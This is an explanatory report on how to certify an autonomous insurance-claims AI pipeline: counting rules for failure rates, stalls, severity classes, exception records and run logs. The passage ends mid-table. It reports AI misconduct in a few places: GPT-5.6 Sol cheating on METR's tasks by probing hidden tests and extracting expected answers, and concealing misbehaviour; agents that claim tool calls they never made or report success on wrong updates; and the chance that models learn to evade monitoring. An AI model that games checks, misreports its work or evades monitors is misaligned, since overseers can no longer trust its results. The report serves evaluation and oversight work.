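# Certifying autonomous AI pipelines for regulated use: run logs and failure-rate evidence

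## What is being approved, and on what kinds of evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing a database entry. An autonomous AI pipeline combines one or more agents with their prompts, tools and checks, and completes a task from start to finish without a person approving each step. In insurance, banking or medicine, the firm that runs such a pipeline is accountable to others for the results. The usual way to arrange this is certification, in which an accountable party states, based on evidence, that a system is fit for a named use. Engineers know what evidence to ask for when the system is a brake or a payroll program, but that question is still open for AI pipelines.

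### A claims pipeline with no reviewer

Some insurers already run nearly autonomous pipelines. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, a system of seven agents that handles claims from Australian households whose food spoiled in a power cut. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent handles data security. Other agents check that the policy covers the loss, that a storm matches the claim, and that nothing points to fraud. A payout agent calculates the amount, and an audit agent summarizes all the decisions for a human employee, who decides on payment. The process takes less than five minutes. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, 95% of these claims are for 500 Australian dollars or less. The company has gone further in German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025.

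A hypothetical insurer wants a pipeline to settle household claims of up to $500, such as food lost in a power cut or a window broken in a storm. The pipeline follows the Australian pattern but has no employee at the end. It has six stages, each with its own agent.

| Stage | What the agent does | Tools | Check before the run goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the customer's message and photographs, asks for missing details | Messaging, document reader | All required fields present |
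| Coverage | Compares the loss with the policy wording | Policy database | Policy active on the date of the loss |
| Event | Confirms that the storm or power cut happened | Weather and power-grid data | Place and date match the claim |
| Fraud | Compares the claim with earlier ones | Claims history, fraud score | Score below a fixed limit |
| Amount | Works out the payment, less the customer's own share | Price lists, calculator | Amount no higher than $500 |
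| Payment | Pays or refuses, and writes to the customer | Bank transfer, claims ledger | Ledger entry matches the decision |

Ordinary code performs the checks in the last column. When a check fails, the run stalls, meaning it stops and waits for a person. Otherwise nobody sees the claim before the insurer pays or refuses it. Each week, claims handlers decide a sample of closed claims again from scratch. This is the insurer's outcome check, a way of telling whether a run succeeded. Suppose 10,000 such claims arrive every month.

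Approval needs to cover this whole arrangement, used on this kind of claim. The language model is one component, and its general quality is weak evidence of how well the arrangement will handle these claims. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks, each with its own records, tools and company policy. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of its attempts at the retail tasks and 8.3% at the auto-insurance tasks. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which asks how insurers could cover the losses that agents cause, reaches a similar position. It argues that an unrestricted general-purpose agent is not a comparable unit of risk, so somebody has to define the unit before insurers can price it. A pipeline that handles only household claims under $500, on one policy wording, comes much closer to being such a unit.

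Three parties must be satisfied before the pipeline runs. The insurer has the most to lose because it stays legally responsible for claims whether or not it uses AI, as industry representatives argue in IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*. An assessor, either an internal audit team or an outside tester, must be able to judge the evidence without relying on the builders' word. The regulator, in the United States usually a state insurance department, is also concerned with customers who never learn that their claims were wrongly refused. Refusals are the most contentious part; for example, a Florida bill that would have required human review of every claim denial passed the state's House but failed in its Senate.

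Removing the employee also raises the standard the system must meet. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. When a reviewer checks its work, most of the errors take only a few minutes of the reviewer's time. Without a reviewer, a 10% failure rate on 10,000 claims a month means a thousand wrong payments and refusals every month.

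### Why it cannot be approved like ordinary software

Approval of conventional software relies on idealised but workable assumptions. Someone writes a specification of what the program must do, and testers check the program against it. A program that gives the right output today will give the same output tomorrow, so a passed test stays valid until the developers change the code. None of these assumptions fits the claims pipeline well.

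A pipeline's outputs can vary between runs, so an insurer's pipeline may pay a claim on one run and refuse the same claim on the next. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks under identical conditions and found that the score changed between runs on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. The average score hardly changed, because some tasks went better the second time and others went worse. An insurer that monitored only its average score would not notice errors shifting from one set of customers to another.

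Lowering a language model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, does not solve this problem. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and still found low consistency of outcomes in all of them. They attributed the remaining variation to computing conditions such as rounding differences in parallel arithmetic and changing load on shared servers.

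Li and colleagues' tests on business tasks, 100 of them in auto insurance, give an idea of the size of the effect. They ran each task 20 times. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts, but it succeeded every time on only 47.5% of the tasks. On the auto-insurance tasks, the best model's success rate was 65.8%. The models had general instructions and a set of tools, and they handled more varied requests than spoiled-food claims. A purpose-built pipeline with checks between its stages would presumably do better, but the insurer would have to demonstrate how much better.

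There is also no full specification to test against. The policy and the customer's account are both in ordinary language, and nobody has written down whether meat that stayed cool for nine hours counts as spoiled. Formal logic can supply part of the missing specification. *ATA* (2025) describes a system that translates an insurer's terms and conditions into logical formulas once, with optional correction by human experts. An automatic theorem prover then derives each coverage decision from those formulas and the facts of the claim, so every decision comes with a proof. But the customer's free text still has to be turned into facts, and an error in that step can make the decision wrong even when the proof is valid.

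Even answer keys written for a benchmark can contain mistakes. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, has 50 airline tasks with answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of them because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Li and colleagues discarded candidate tasks with ambiguous goals or outcomes that no check could verify. An insurer can't screen its cases this way because its customers decide what to send in.

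The last difficulty is that few insurers build their own language models. Allianz, for example, has a partnership with the developer Anthropic. A supplier can update or withdraw a model while the insurer's own code stays the same, so the pipeline that pays claims in June may differ from the one that passed its tests in March. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence holds only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged. Whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, they want the firm to document the change and retest whatever it affects.

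### Process, record and rate

A firm can offer three kinds of evidence for its pipeline, and much confusion comes from offering one kind when the question requires another.

Process evidence covers how people built the system and how they govern it. For the claims pipeline, it would include the design documents, the list of who may change a prompt, the agreement with the model supplier, and an analysis of what could go wrong at each stage. Regulators ask for much of this. Since March 2026, 12 US states have been piloting an AI Systems Evaluation Tool from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate. NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) describes the tool as a way to help regulators understand how insurers use AI and whether their governance may be effective. *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program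 to 12 States*, from the law firm Fenwick, lists four exhibits: the extent of AI use, the governance framework, details of high-risk systems, and data. Adoption is expected in November 2026. Process evidence can show that competent people foresaw particular failures and added controls against them, but it does not show whether the controls work, and a firm with exemplary paperwork can still pay the wrong amount on a claim.

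Record evidence shows what the system did in each run. Its main form is the run log, which records what the run started with, what happened at every step, what came out, and who or what judged it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a bare pass or fail hides too much. When a coding agent repairs a fault, the test passes whether the agent understood the fault or copied the repair from the project's history. Likewise, the claims pipeline could pay a correct $250 even though the weather service had failed to answer and the Event agent had assumed a storm. The customer would have no reason to complain, but the next claim, from a town that had no storm, would go through in the same way.

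Logs also reveal silent failures, wrong results that reach the customer without any alarm. When Li and colleagues sorted failed attempts by their traces, an average of 10.3% were wrong updates. In these, the tool call worked but the agent made an error such as changing the wrong record or entering a wrong status, in some cases while reporting success. Record evidence can show what happened in the runs on file, including how the pipeline reached a right answer, but even a perfect account of last month's 10,000 claims doesn't establish how the pipeline will handle next month's.

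Rate evidence shows how often the system fails, so it needs a count of failures and a count of opportunities to fail. Pan and colleagues show why the second count matters with data on self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded 58. But Zoox had 0.593 disengagements per thousand miles, about seven times Waymo's rate of 0.083. In the claims pipeline, the natural unit for counting opportunities to fail is the run, one attempt at one claim.

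A percentage alone is not rate evidence. *Governing the Edge* (2026) mentions an earlier multi-agent system for evaluating property claims with a reported accuracy of "up to 92.9%". The words "up to" mean that this was the best of several results. At that accuracy, the imaginary insurer would get about 710 claims wrong every month, but nobody could rely on even that estimate without knowing how many claims the figure was based on, what kinds of claims they were, and who decided which answers were right. With those facts, rate evidence can show how high the failure rate might still be, provided that future claims resemble those counted.

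### What a failure rate, a sample and a confidence level are

The failure rate of a batch of 100,000 fuses is the proportion that are defective. Testing a fuse destroys it, so the buyer tests a sample and infers the batch's failure rate from the results. The failure rate of the claims pipeline, p, is the probability that a run drawn from the intended use ends in a failure. It also has to be inferred from a sample, but the runs it covers include claims that have yet to arrive.

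Suppose the buyer tests 50 fuses and all of them work. If one fuse in 100 were defective, this would still happen about 60% of the time, so the result does little to distinguish a batch with 1% defects from a perfect one. A batch with 1% defects would produce 300 good fuses in a row slightly less than 5% of the time. So if the buyer tests 300 fuses and all of them work, either the defect rate is below 1% or something has happened that had less than one chance in 20.

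A 95% confidence level means that a buyer who always demands 300 clean tests will accept at most five in every 100 batches with 1% defects or more. It does not mean that this particular batch has a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on how good the factory's batches usually are. The upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the sample does not rule out, here about 1%, and a short formula gives it for any number of runs and failures. For the insurer, 300 flawless test claims would therefore still be consistent with nearly 100 wrong decisions a month.

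The reasoning holds only if the buyer picks fuses at random from the whole batch, because fuses from a single hour of production might all come from a machine that was running well at the time. The pipeline's test cases also have to match its operational profile, which is the mix of claims and conditions it will meet in use, in the same proportions. Testing it on three hundred spoiled-freezer claims from one suburb would give the insurer almost no evidence about how it handles claims for broken windows.

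The requirement that firms most easily miss is independence, which means that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. Claims from the same storm are not independent, because if the weather data carry the wrong date, every claim that depends on them goes wrong together. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to turn out alike. Li and colleagues made 10,140 attempts with each model, 20 for each of their 507 tasks, so they calculated their margins of error task by task. For Claude Opus 5, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, was 1.9 percentage points. Ten thousand independent attempts would have reduced it to about 0.5, so the attempts they made provided about as much information as 600 independent ones.

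A confidence level accounts only for random sampling error. It does not account for a biased sample, handlers who approve wrong refusals in the weekly check, or a supplier who replaces the model after the test.

In a certificate for the claims pipeline, an accountable party would state, at a given confidence level, that the pipeline's p is below the highest acceptable rate, p*, on this operational profile. The insurer, the assessor and the regulator need to know what kinds of evidence, and how much, would support letting the pipeline pay and refuse claims on its own. They also need to know when an observed success rate, whether 97% in a trial or 300 claims without an error, is informative about the pipeline's reliability on future claims.

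## What counts as a run, a failure and an exception

A success rate, such as 97%, depends on what the tester counts as a run and what they count as a success. The tester has to decide whether a run that timed out belongs in the total, whether a second attempt replaces the first or counts separately, and whether a right answer counts as a success if the agent reached it by a method its instructions forbid. Two honest testers who decide these points differently can report very different rates from the same runs.

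In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, this is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task ruled out. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

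| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Excluding the cheating attempts also affects the result, because it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that provide the most information about the horizon. This is why the interval extends to more than a year. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

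If the Event agent in a claims pipeline assumes a storm that it never confirmed and the payment still turns out right, an insurer that looks only at payments counts the run as a success. Pan and colleagues want failure definitions to cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes, which would make this run a failure. The insurer has to choose a definition before it starts counting, because afterwards it will know which one gives the result it prefers.

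### The unit and the denominator

The insurer could count failures per stage, per payment, per hour or per claim. Suppose 18 of 1,000 claims end wrongly, each because of one mistake at one of the six stages. The failure rate is then 0.3% per stage (18 errors in 6,000 stage executions) and 1.8% per claim. The stage rate helps the builders find a weak agent, but only the claim rate measures how often customers' claims end wrongly.

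An hourly failure rate suits equipment that works continuously, such as a pump. For a pipeline that processes storm claims, the rate would depend mostly on the weather, and the pipeline would look reliable in a calm month because it processed few claims.

Transactions, meaning actions with an effect outside the pipeline, need their own count when one run can cause several. If the bank carries out a transfer but its confirmation gets lost, an agent may send the money again. A check that only confirms the claim was paid will miss the duplicate. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore measures duplicate actions separately from task success. In its tests, as faults got worse, an ordinary agent's success at activating a customer's account fell from 92% to 64%, while an agent with a protective layer around its tool calls stayed at 100%. The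 two did about equally well on an invoice task.

The main unit remains the run, which starts when the customer's message arrives and ends when the pipeline pays, refuses, stalls or breaks off. The denominator should contain every run that started. If it contains only finished runs, it leaves out the claims that were too hard to finish, and the pipeline looks better than it is.

The definition of the denominator also includes the conditions under which the runs took place. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) reported that 4,179 of 10,000 turns (41.79%) were defective. A turn is a single exchange in a conversation, and these came from 1,000 sessions with finance and healthcare agents.

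| Defect type | Turns | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,385 | 13.9% |
| Tool use | 1,381 | 13.8% |
| Hallucination, or unsupported claims | 1,314 | 13.1% |
| Claiming a tool call that never happened | 99 | 1.0% |

The 42% of turns that went wrong came from adversarial tests, and Bousetouane himself warns against reading the results as production rates. ProofAgent Harness, a testing tool from the company he works for, confronts agents with traps designed to expose their weaknesses. A small language model scored the turns by playing three roles that debated until they reached a consensus, with a larger model as a fallback.

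The 41.79% total also combines results from six agents. Bousetouane split the turns equally among three Llama models of different strength, each run with a poor and a full version of its context (instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and guardrails). The weakest model with poor context failed on 98.44% of turns, and the middle model with full context on 0.54%. A different mixture of these agents could have produced almost any total between those two rates. The differences between the agents are more informative. Full context cut the strongest model's defect rate from 48.98% to 0.84%, so a firm that tests a model without its real instructions and tools learns little about its pipeline.

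The study counts defects by turn, but the failure rate per session is closer to what a customer experiences. If every session had ten turns, the 4,179 defects could fall in as few as 418 sessions or in all 1,000, so the failure rate per session could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The study also assigns each defective turn only one primary type, so a turn in which an agent invented a fact and then acted on it unsafely is counted in only one of the four rows.

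### Retries, timeouts and rescues

Benchmark designers treat unfinished runs in incompatible ways. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, marks any task that takes more than five minutes as failed. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on personal computers, repeats the task after a hard timeout, an empty answer or an answer the scoring program cannot read, and counts only wrong answers as failures. An agent that hangs on one task in ten and gets the others right would score 90% under EffGen's rule and possibly 100% under HippoCamp's.

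Evaluators can't look up the right rule in one place. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for evaluators, excludes tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for agent reliability.

The length of the time limit can matter as much as how runs that exceed it are counted. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and found that more than half of the failed attempts had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one harness than in another, and most of that gap closed when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. A customer with a thawed freezer can probably wait an hour for a decision, so the insurer has no reason to count a 20-minute run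 as a failure. The insurer should publish its time limit together with the failure rate.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear rule for which broken runs count against an agent. The researchers tested agents on repairs to computer systems, such as recovering a failed database. If something broke during setup, before the agent could act, they restarted the run without scoring it. Once the agent had control, every attempt counted, including those that ended in a timeout, a crash or damage by the agent. An attempt scored zero if the agent left the system too damaged to check. Otherwise, an agent could get a new attempt by wrecking the system.

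When a tester does repeat a run, the first error should stay on file. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, can rerun cases that end in an error and, according to the institute's *Handling Errors*, stores the original errors with the new result. *Handling Errors* also warns that retries can cause distribution shift, a change in the mix of cases, if errors affect some cases more than others. For example, if Intake crashes mainly on long messages with many photographs, and the insurer repeats those runs until one finishes, the results will include these hard claims only from runs that didn't crash.

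"Refusal" can mean two things here. The pipeline can refuse a claim, which is a decision and may be right or wrong. The language model can also refuse to continue, for example because it misclassifies a photograph of a burnt kitchen as disturbing content, and then there is no decision. If a person picks up the claim, the run counts as stalled. If nobody does, the customer never gets an answer, and the run counts as a failure.

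Abandoned runs need a recorded reason, because only some of them are evidence about how well the pipeline works. A run is such evidence if the customer gives up after Intake has asked for the same photograph three times, but not if the customer withdraws because the food turned out to be still frozen. A human rescue, in which a handler completes or corrects a run, is good service, but the insurer can't count it as a success for a pipeline that is supposed to work without a handler.

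### Silent failures and stalls

The customer bears the loss from a silent failure and may never discover it. A stall takes up a handler's time and delays the payment, but everyone involved knows about it. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) argue that a single pass rate hides the trade-off between silent failures and stalls. They write about software development agents, whose runs each end in a correct result, a silent failure or a stall.

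They compare two ways of organizing the checks. If the checks are only instructions in a prompt, the agent that made a mistake also decides whether to look for it. Nothing can stop the run, so it never stalls, and its mistakes reach users. The alternative is a gate, a check that the agent cannot skip. When the gate finds a mistake, the agent gets a limited number of attempts to repair it. If those fail, the work waits for a person. Some mistakes still get through, but others that would have been silent failures become stalls.

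Suppose a pipeline without a gate gets 950 of 1,000 claims right and 50 wrong. A gate then stops 40 of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, 20 of the right ones. The pipeline now delivers 930 right decisions and 10 wrong ones, and 60 claims wait for a handler. A benchmark that allows no human intervention scores those 60 stalls as failures, so the pass rate drops from 95% to 93% even though the gate stopped four-fifths of the wrong decisions. Prifti and colleagues point out that such a benchmark measures the sum of silent failures and stalls, regardless of the split. Halting a run can lower the score but never raise it, but repair attempts before a halt can raise it substantially. In Prifti and colleagues' tests on software bugs, a process with enforced checks and self-correction raised the share of tasks solved by 14 to 22 percentage points.

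The argument is simple arithmetic and holds for the claims pipeline too. How useful the gate is depends on how often it stops good work, which Prifti and colleagues have only simulated. In one simulation, three reviewers were each right only half the time. When all three had to approve, they let through 1.6% of the bad work and rejected 87.6% of the good work. When one approval was enough, those figures were 10.5% and 52.5%. Real reviewers should do better, but Prifti and colleagues accept that only data from deployment can show how much a human behind the gate helps.

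The insurer should also set a deadline after which an unattended stall counts as a failure, because a customer whose case sits unread in the queue for three weeks has in effect been refused without receiving a letter.

### One ledger, three failure rates

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive in a week and handlers make a fresh decision on every claim the pipeline decided, so the insurer knows which decisions were wrong. The numbers are invented, but every kind of entry could appear in a real ledger.

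| What happened | Claims | Right decisions | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline decided in one run without any exception | 840 | 828 | 12 |
| Pipeline decided in one run after retrying a step | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| First run timed out, second run decided | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Run stalled, a handler overrode the failed check, and the pipeline decided | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Run stalled and a handler decided the claim | 45 | – | – |
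| Customer withdrew | 10 | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 927 | 18 |

A consumer advocate, a claims manager and an engineer could each calculate a failure rate from this ledger and defend it.

| Counting rule | Failures | Denominator | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer advocate: the pipeline delivered a wrong decision | 18 | 945 claims it decided | 1.9% |
| Claims manager: the decision was wrong or a handler had to help | 77 | 990 claims not withdrawn | 7.8% |
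| Engineer: the run timed out, needed a handler or ended wrongly | 107 | 1,030 runs started | 10.4% |

The manager's 77 failures are the 17 wrong decisions that no handler touched, the 15 overrides and the 45 claims that handlers decided. The engineer adds the 30 timeouts and counts runs instead of claims. There were 1,030 runs because 30 claims needed a second one. If the highest acceptable rate were 2%, the pipeline would pass under the advocate's rule and fail badly under the others.

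Each rule has reasonable variations. Pan and colleagues hold that a system behaves reliably when it recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Suppose 27 of the 45 claims that handlers decided raised a real question, such as a disputed policy wording, and the other 18 were routine. If the 27 justified stalls don't count as failures, the manager's failure rate drops to 5.1%.

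The advocate's rule is the right one for protecting customers, but the insurer can lower its failure rate under that rule by giving difficult claims to people. Suppose it lowers the limit on the fraud score, and 100 more claims stall, six of which would have ended in wrong decisions. The advocate's rate falls from 1.9% to 1.4%, while the manager's rises from 7.8% to 17.3%. An assessor who sees only one rate can't tell whether the agents have improved or the handlers are taking more of the claims. The insurer should therefore report wrong decisions, justified stalls and unjustified stalls separately, along with the number of runs started.

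### Severity classes

Some of the 18 wrong decisions did far more harm than others, so the insurer needs to sort them into classes by severity. The classes also differ in which claims they can affect. For example, the pipeline can wrongly refuse only a valid claim. Suppose 900 of the 945 claims deserved payment and 45 did not.

| Severity | Failure | Opportunities | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
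| Severe | Valid claim refused | 900 valid claims | 4 | 0.4% |
| Serious | Payment for a loss the policy excludes | 45 invalid claims | 3 | 6.7% |
| Moderate | Valid claim paid twice or in the wrong amount | 896 valid claims paid | 5 | 0.6% |
| Minor | Right decision and amount, misleading letter | 945 decisions | 6 | 0.6% |

The pipeline paid one in 15 of the claims it should have refused, which the overall rate of 1.9% does not show. Invalid claims were rare that week, so those errors barely affected the overall rate. If people learned that the pipeline paid some invalid claims, the share of such claims would rise, and so would the overall rate. The one-in-15 estimate is also much less certain than the others because it is based on only 45 claims.

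Pan and colleagues suggest approximating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. They also note that severity is often heavy-tailed for agents, meaning that most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. An average from a week without a catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to the true risk. A misleading letter might cost the insurer $20, whereas an agent that sends one customer's bank details to hundreds of others could cost it millions. The ledger has no such case, but it still needs a separate line for catastrophic failures, showing zero, so that nobody mistakes their absence for a low average cost.

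Partial credit can hide failures in an average score, much as mixing severities does. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the strongest system averaged 89.2% of the available marks but completed only 28 of its 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%). Across all 18 systems, the pass rate was 91.5% for checks on whether the immediate repair worked, 80.9% for checks on whether it lasted, and 38.9% for checks on whether the agent had cleaned up. The cleanup checks came from only two tasks, so they don't show how often agents in general fail to clean up.

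### Exception records

In the ledger, 150 claims involved a retry, a timeout, an override or another stall. Each needs an exception record of how the run departed from its normal course. The software should record the facts immediately, and people should add their judgments later.

| Field | Example | Who fills it in, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, run, time, stage and pipeline version | Claim 4417, run 1, 9 June 14:02, Event stage | Software, at once |
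| Trigger | Weather service did not answer within 30 seconds | Software, at once |
| Response | Agent asked again and received an answer | Software, at once |
| Effects outside the pipeline so far | None | Software, at once |
| End of the run | Paid $250 | Software, when the run ends |
| Cause | Overloaded supplier | Claims handler, within a week |
| Actual and possible harm | None, but could have led to a wrong refusal | Claims handler, within a week |
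| Correction | Use a second weather service | Builders, when they make the change |

Prifti and colleagues' software produces part of this record whenever it halts. It lists the type of halt, which reviewers blocked the work, their reasons and the resulting decision, all in machine-readable form. The last field in the table comes from a reliability engineering practice called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). Pan and colleagues want firms to use FRACAS for AI systems so that they can compare performance before and after each correction.

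Prifti and colleagues' reviewers also grade problems, but by what should happen next. A "warn" is a problem the agent may try to repair, and a "blocker" is one that needs a person. A warn becomes a blocker when the repair attempts run out. These grades are a poor guide to harm, so a record needs a harm grade as well. A missing postcode might block a run and hurt nobody, while an agent might easily repair a wrong bank account number that would have sent the money to a stranger.

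The agent that caused an exception should not classify it. Prifti and colleagues cite research showing that language models favor their own output when they act as judges. Builders also have an interest in the result, so the insurer should have claims handlers who did not build the pipeline classify the exceptions before anyone calculates the rates. If a handler later changes a classification, the original should remain visible.

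Even careful classifiers disagree about causes. Buchanan and colleagues used AI auditors to sort defects in benchmark tasks and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Two strong auditors reached 0.80 on the type of defect. Cheaper ones agreed reasonably well on which tasks were defective, but scored only 0.21 to 0.41 on whether something outside the task had changed since its release. For that question, the researchers relied on rerunning a known correct solution. The insurer can similarly have two handlers independently classify the same sample of exceptions, and replay a claim when they disagree.

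### Near misses and empty logs

A near miss is a run that came close to a failure but ended well. A fraud check may catch a duplicate claim that the Coverage agent should have stopped, or a handler dealing with a stall may notice that the pipeline was about to pay the wrong person. An assessor can see from the exception records, but not from the failures alone, how often the earlier safeguards didn't work and therefore how much depends on the last one.

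Exceptions also accumulate faster than failures. The ledger has 18 wrong decisions and 150 claims with exceptions, so a change in the pipeline may show up in the exceptions weeks earlier. In these invented numbers, the pipeline got 5.7% of decisions wrong on claims with exceptions and 1.4% on claims without them. *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which language models play a strategy game against each other, provides some real evidence for such a link. Models with many failed calls also tended to make more illegal moves and lose more often. One model, MiniMax M3, finished near the top despite 28 failed calls, which were mostly timeouts caused partly by its provider's slow service. Without a recorded cause, those failed calls would have looked like a weakness of the model.

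Checking only the runs with exceptions would have missed 12 of the 18 wrong decisions in the ledger. Those 12 came from runs with no exception, and the handlers found them only on a second look.

A log with no exceptions may mean that the pipeline ran smoothly or that the recorder missed what happened. Gao and colleagues had a judge model search the agents' action logs for dangerous commands. It flagged nothing for the strongest system, Claude Code with Fable 5, or for one of the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But the researchers had action logs for all 36 of Fable 5's attempts and for only one of Flash-Lite's. They note that the absence of a flag "is not evidence of safe completion", and their reviews of the existing logs were also incomplete.

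Monitoring can also miss failures because the system has learned to evade it. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehavior, since this suggested that the monitoring would also catch worse behavior. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such problems, because they might have learned to evade detection.

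The insurer's pipeline, which handles 10,000 claims a month, calls its weather service thousands of times, and some of those calls will fail. If the log shows no retries for a month, an assessor should ask the weather service for its list of outages. If the service was down for an hour on 9 June and the pipeline's log shows only runs without errors for that hour, either the recorder missed the errors or the Event agent confirmed storms without weather data.

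## What a complete run log contains and how completeness is shown

An assessor who relies on a log needs enough detail for an outsider to reconstruct a run and judge it again, and evidence that nothing is missing.

A log is complete within a run if it holds every step of that run, and complete across runs if it holds every run that started. It is unaltered if its records have not changed since the software wrote them. A log can have some of these properties without the others. For example, an insurer could have unaltered records of every step for 970 claims and no records for 30 others.

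### What an outsider needs to judge a run again

In claim 4417, the weather service timed out, the Event agent queried it again, and the pipeline paid $250. Someone checking that decision months later needs the following.

| Part of the log | Entry for claim 4417 | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Run 1, 9 June, 14:01, started by an email | Whether the run belongs in the count |
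| Input | The email and three photographs, exactly as they arrived | Whether the pipeline read the claim correctly |
| Instructions | The full text each agent received, with the policy wording and the descriptions of its tools | Whether the agents followed the rules |
| Versions | Model release, settings, prompts, tools and code | Which pipeline made the decision |
| Model calls | Text sent and text returned, with times | Where a mistake began |
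| Tool calls | Each request and its result, such as the weather service's reply | Whether the facts came from a source |
| Exceptions | Timeout at 14:02, then a second request | How far the run departed from its normal course |
| Final output | Payment, letter to the customer, ledger entry | Whether the effects match the decision |
| Outcome check | A handler who had not seen the pipeline's decision also chose $250 | Who judged the run, and on what information |

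The middle rows take up most of the space. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the sequence of steps a trajectory. They want each step to be recorded with the agent's reasoning, the action it proposed, the action it took and the result. They argue that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, because a wrong decision at step 7 of a long run may not show until step 50. For example, if Intake misreads the date of a power cut, the first visible sign may be a refusal letter four stages later.

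Kirgis and colleagues point out that what an agent sees can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards because it comes from several places, including the task, the software around the model and the model's supplier. The insurer should therefore save the text it actually sent to the model. A template with blanks for the customer's details is not enough, because it would not show errors made in filling them in. If the supplier adds instructions that the insurer can't see, the log should at least state that.

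A log that records requests but not their results can be wrong about what happened. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the records of 45 real working sessions in which one developer used an AI coding agent between April and October 2026. Of the agent's 3,548 requests to change a file, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded, so a log of requests alone would show 40 changes that were never made. In the claims pipeline, such a log would show a customer as paid when the bank had rejected the transfer.

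Khan and K S also compared the agent's claims to have finished work with evidence that the work had been checked. The agent marked 322 items on its own to-do list as completed after editing files for them. For 186 of these (57.8%), no check ran between the edits and the mark. They estimated that 23.4% of the stretches of work in which the agent changed code ended without any check after the last change.

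That second estimate is uncertain. The program that looked for checks initially found none in 42.1% of these stretches. Three revisions lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the early rules had missed some of the ways the agent tested its work. Khan then inspected samples of 30 by hand and corrected the figure for the remaining errors, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The data come from one person using one product, and the program could detect only whether a check ran, not whether the work passed. Even so, an agent's statement that it has finished is poor evidence that the work is right. The log needs a separate entry for the outcome check, and something other than the agent should write it.

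Kirgis and colleagues want the grading entry to include what the grader received, the marking rules and the decision, because grading adds variation. A handler who sees the pipeline's decision before making their own will probably agree with it more often, and an assessor can allow for this only if the log shows what the handler saw.

A technical log may leave out other things people do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. When a handler overrides a failed check, the log should show what information the handler had and why they let the claim continue.

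An insurer can test whether its logs contain enough information by giving the logs of 50 closed claims to a handler who has never seen them and asking the handler to decide each claim from its log alone. Each claim the handler can't decide suggests that its log is missing something it should have recorded.

### What reading the logs can change

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test score supports a decision to deploy an agent only through a chain of inferences. They closely read hundreds of public agent logs and drew on reports by testing organizations to collect cases in which logs showed that one of these inferences failed. They sorted the cases into three groups.

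| Threat | What goes wrong | Examples they collected | Equivalent in the claims pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
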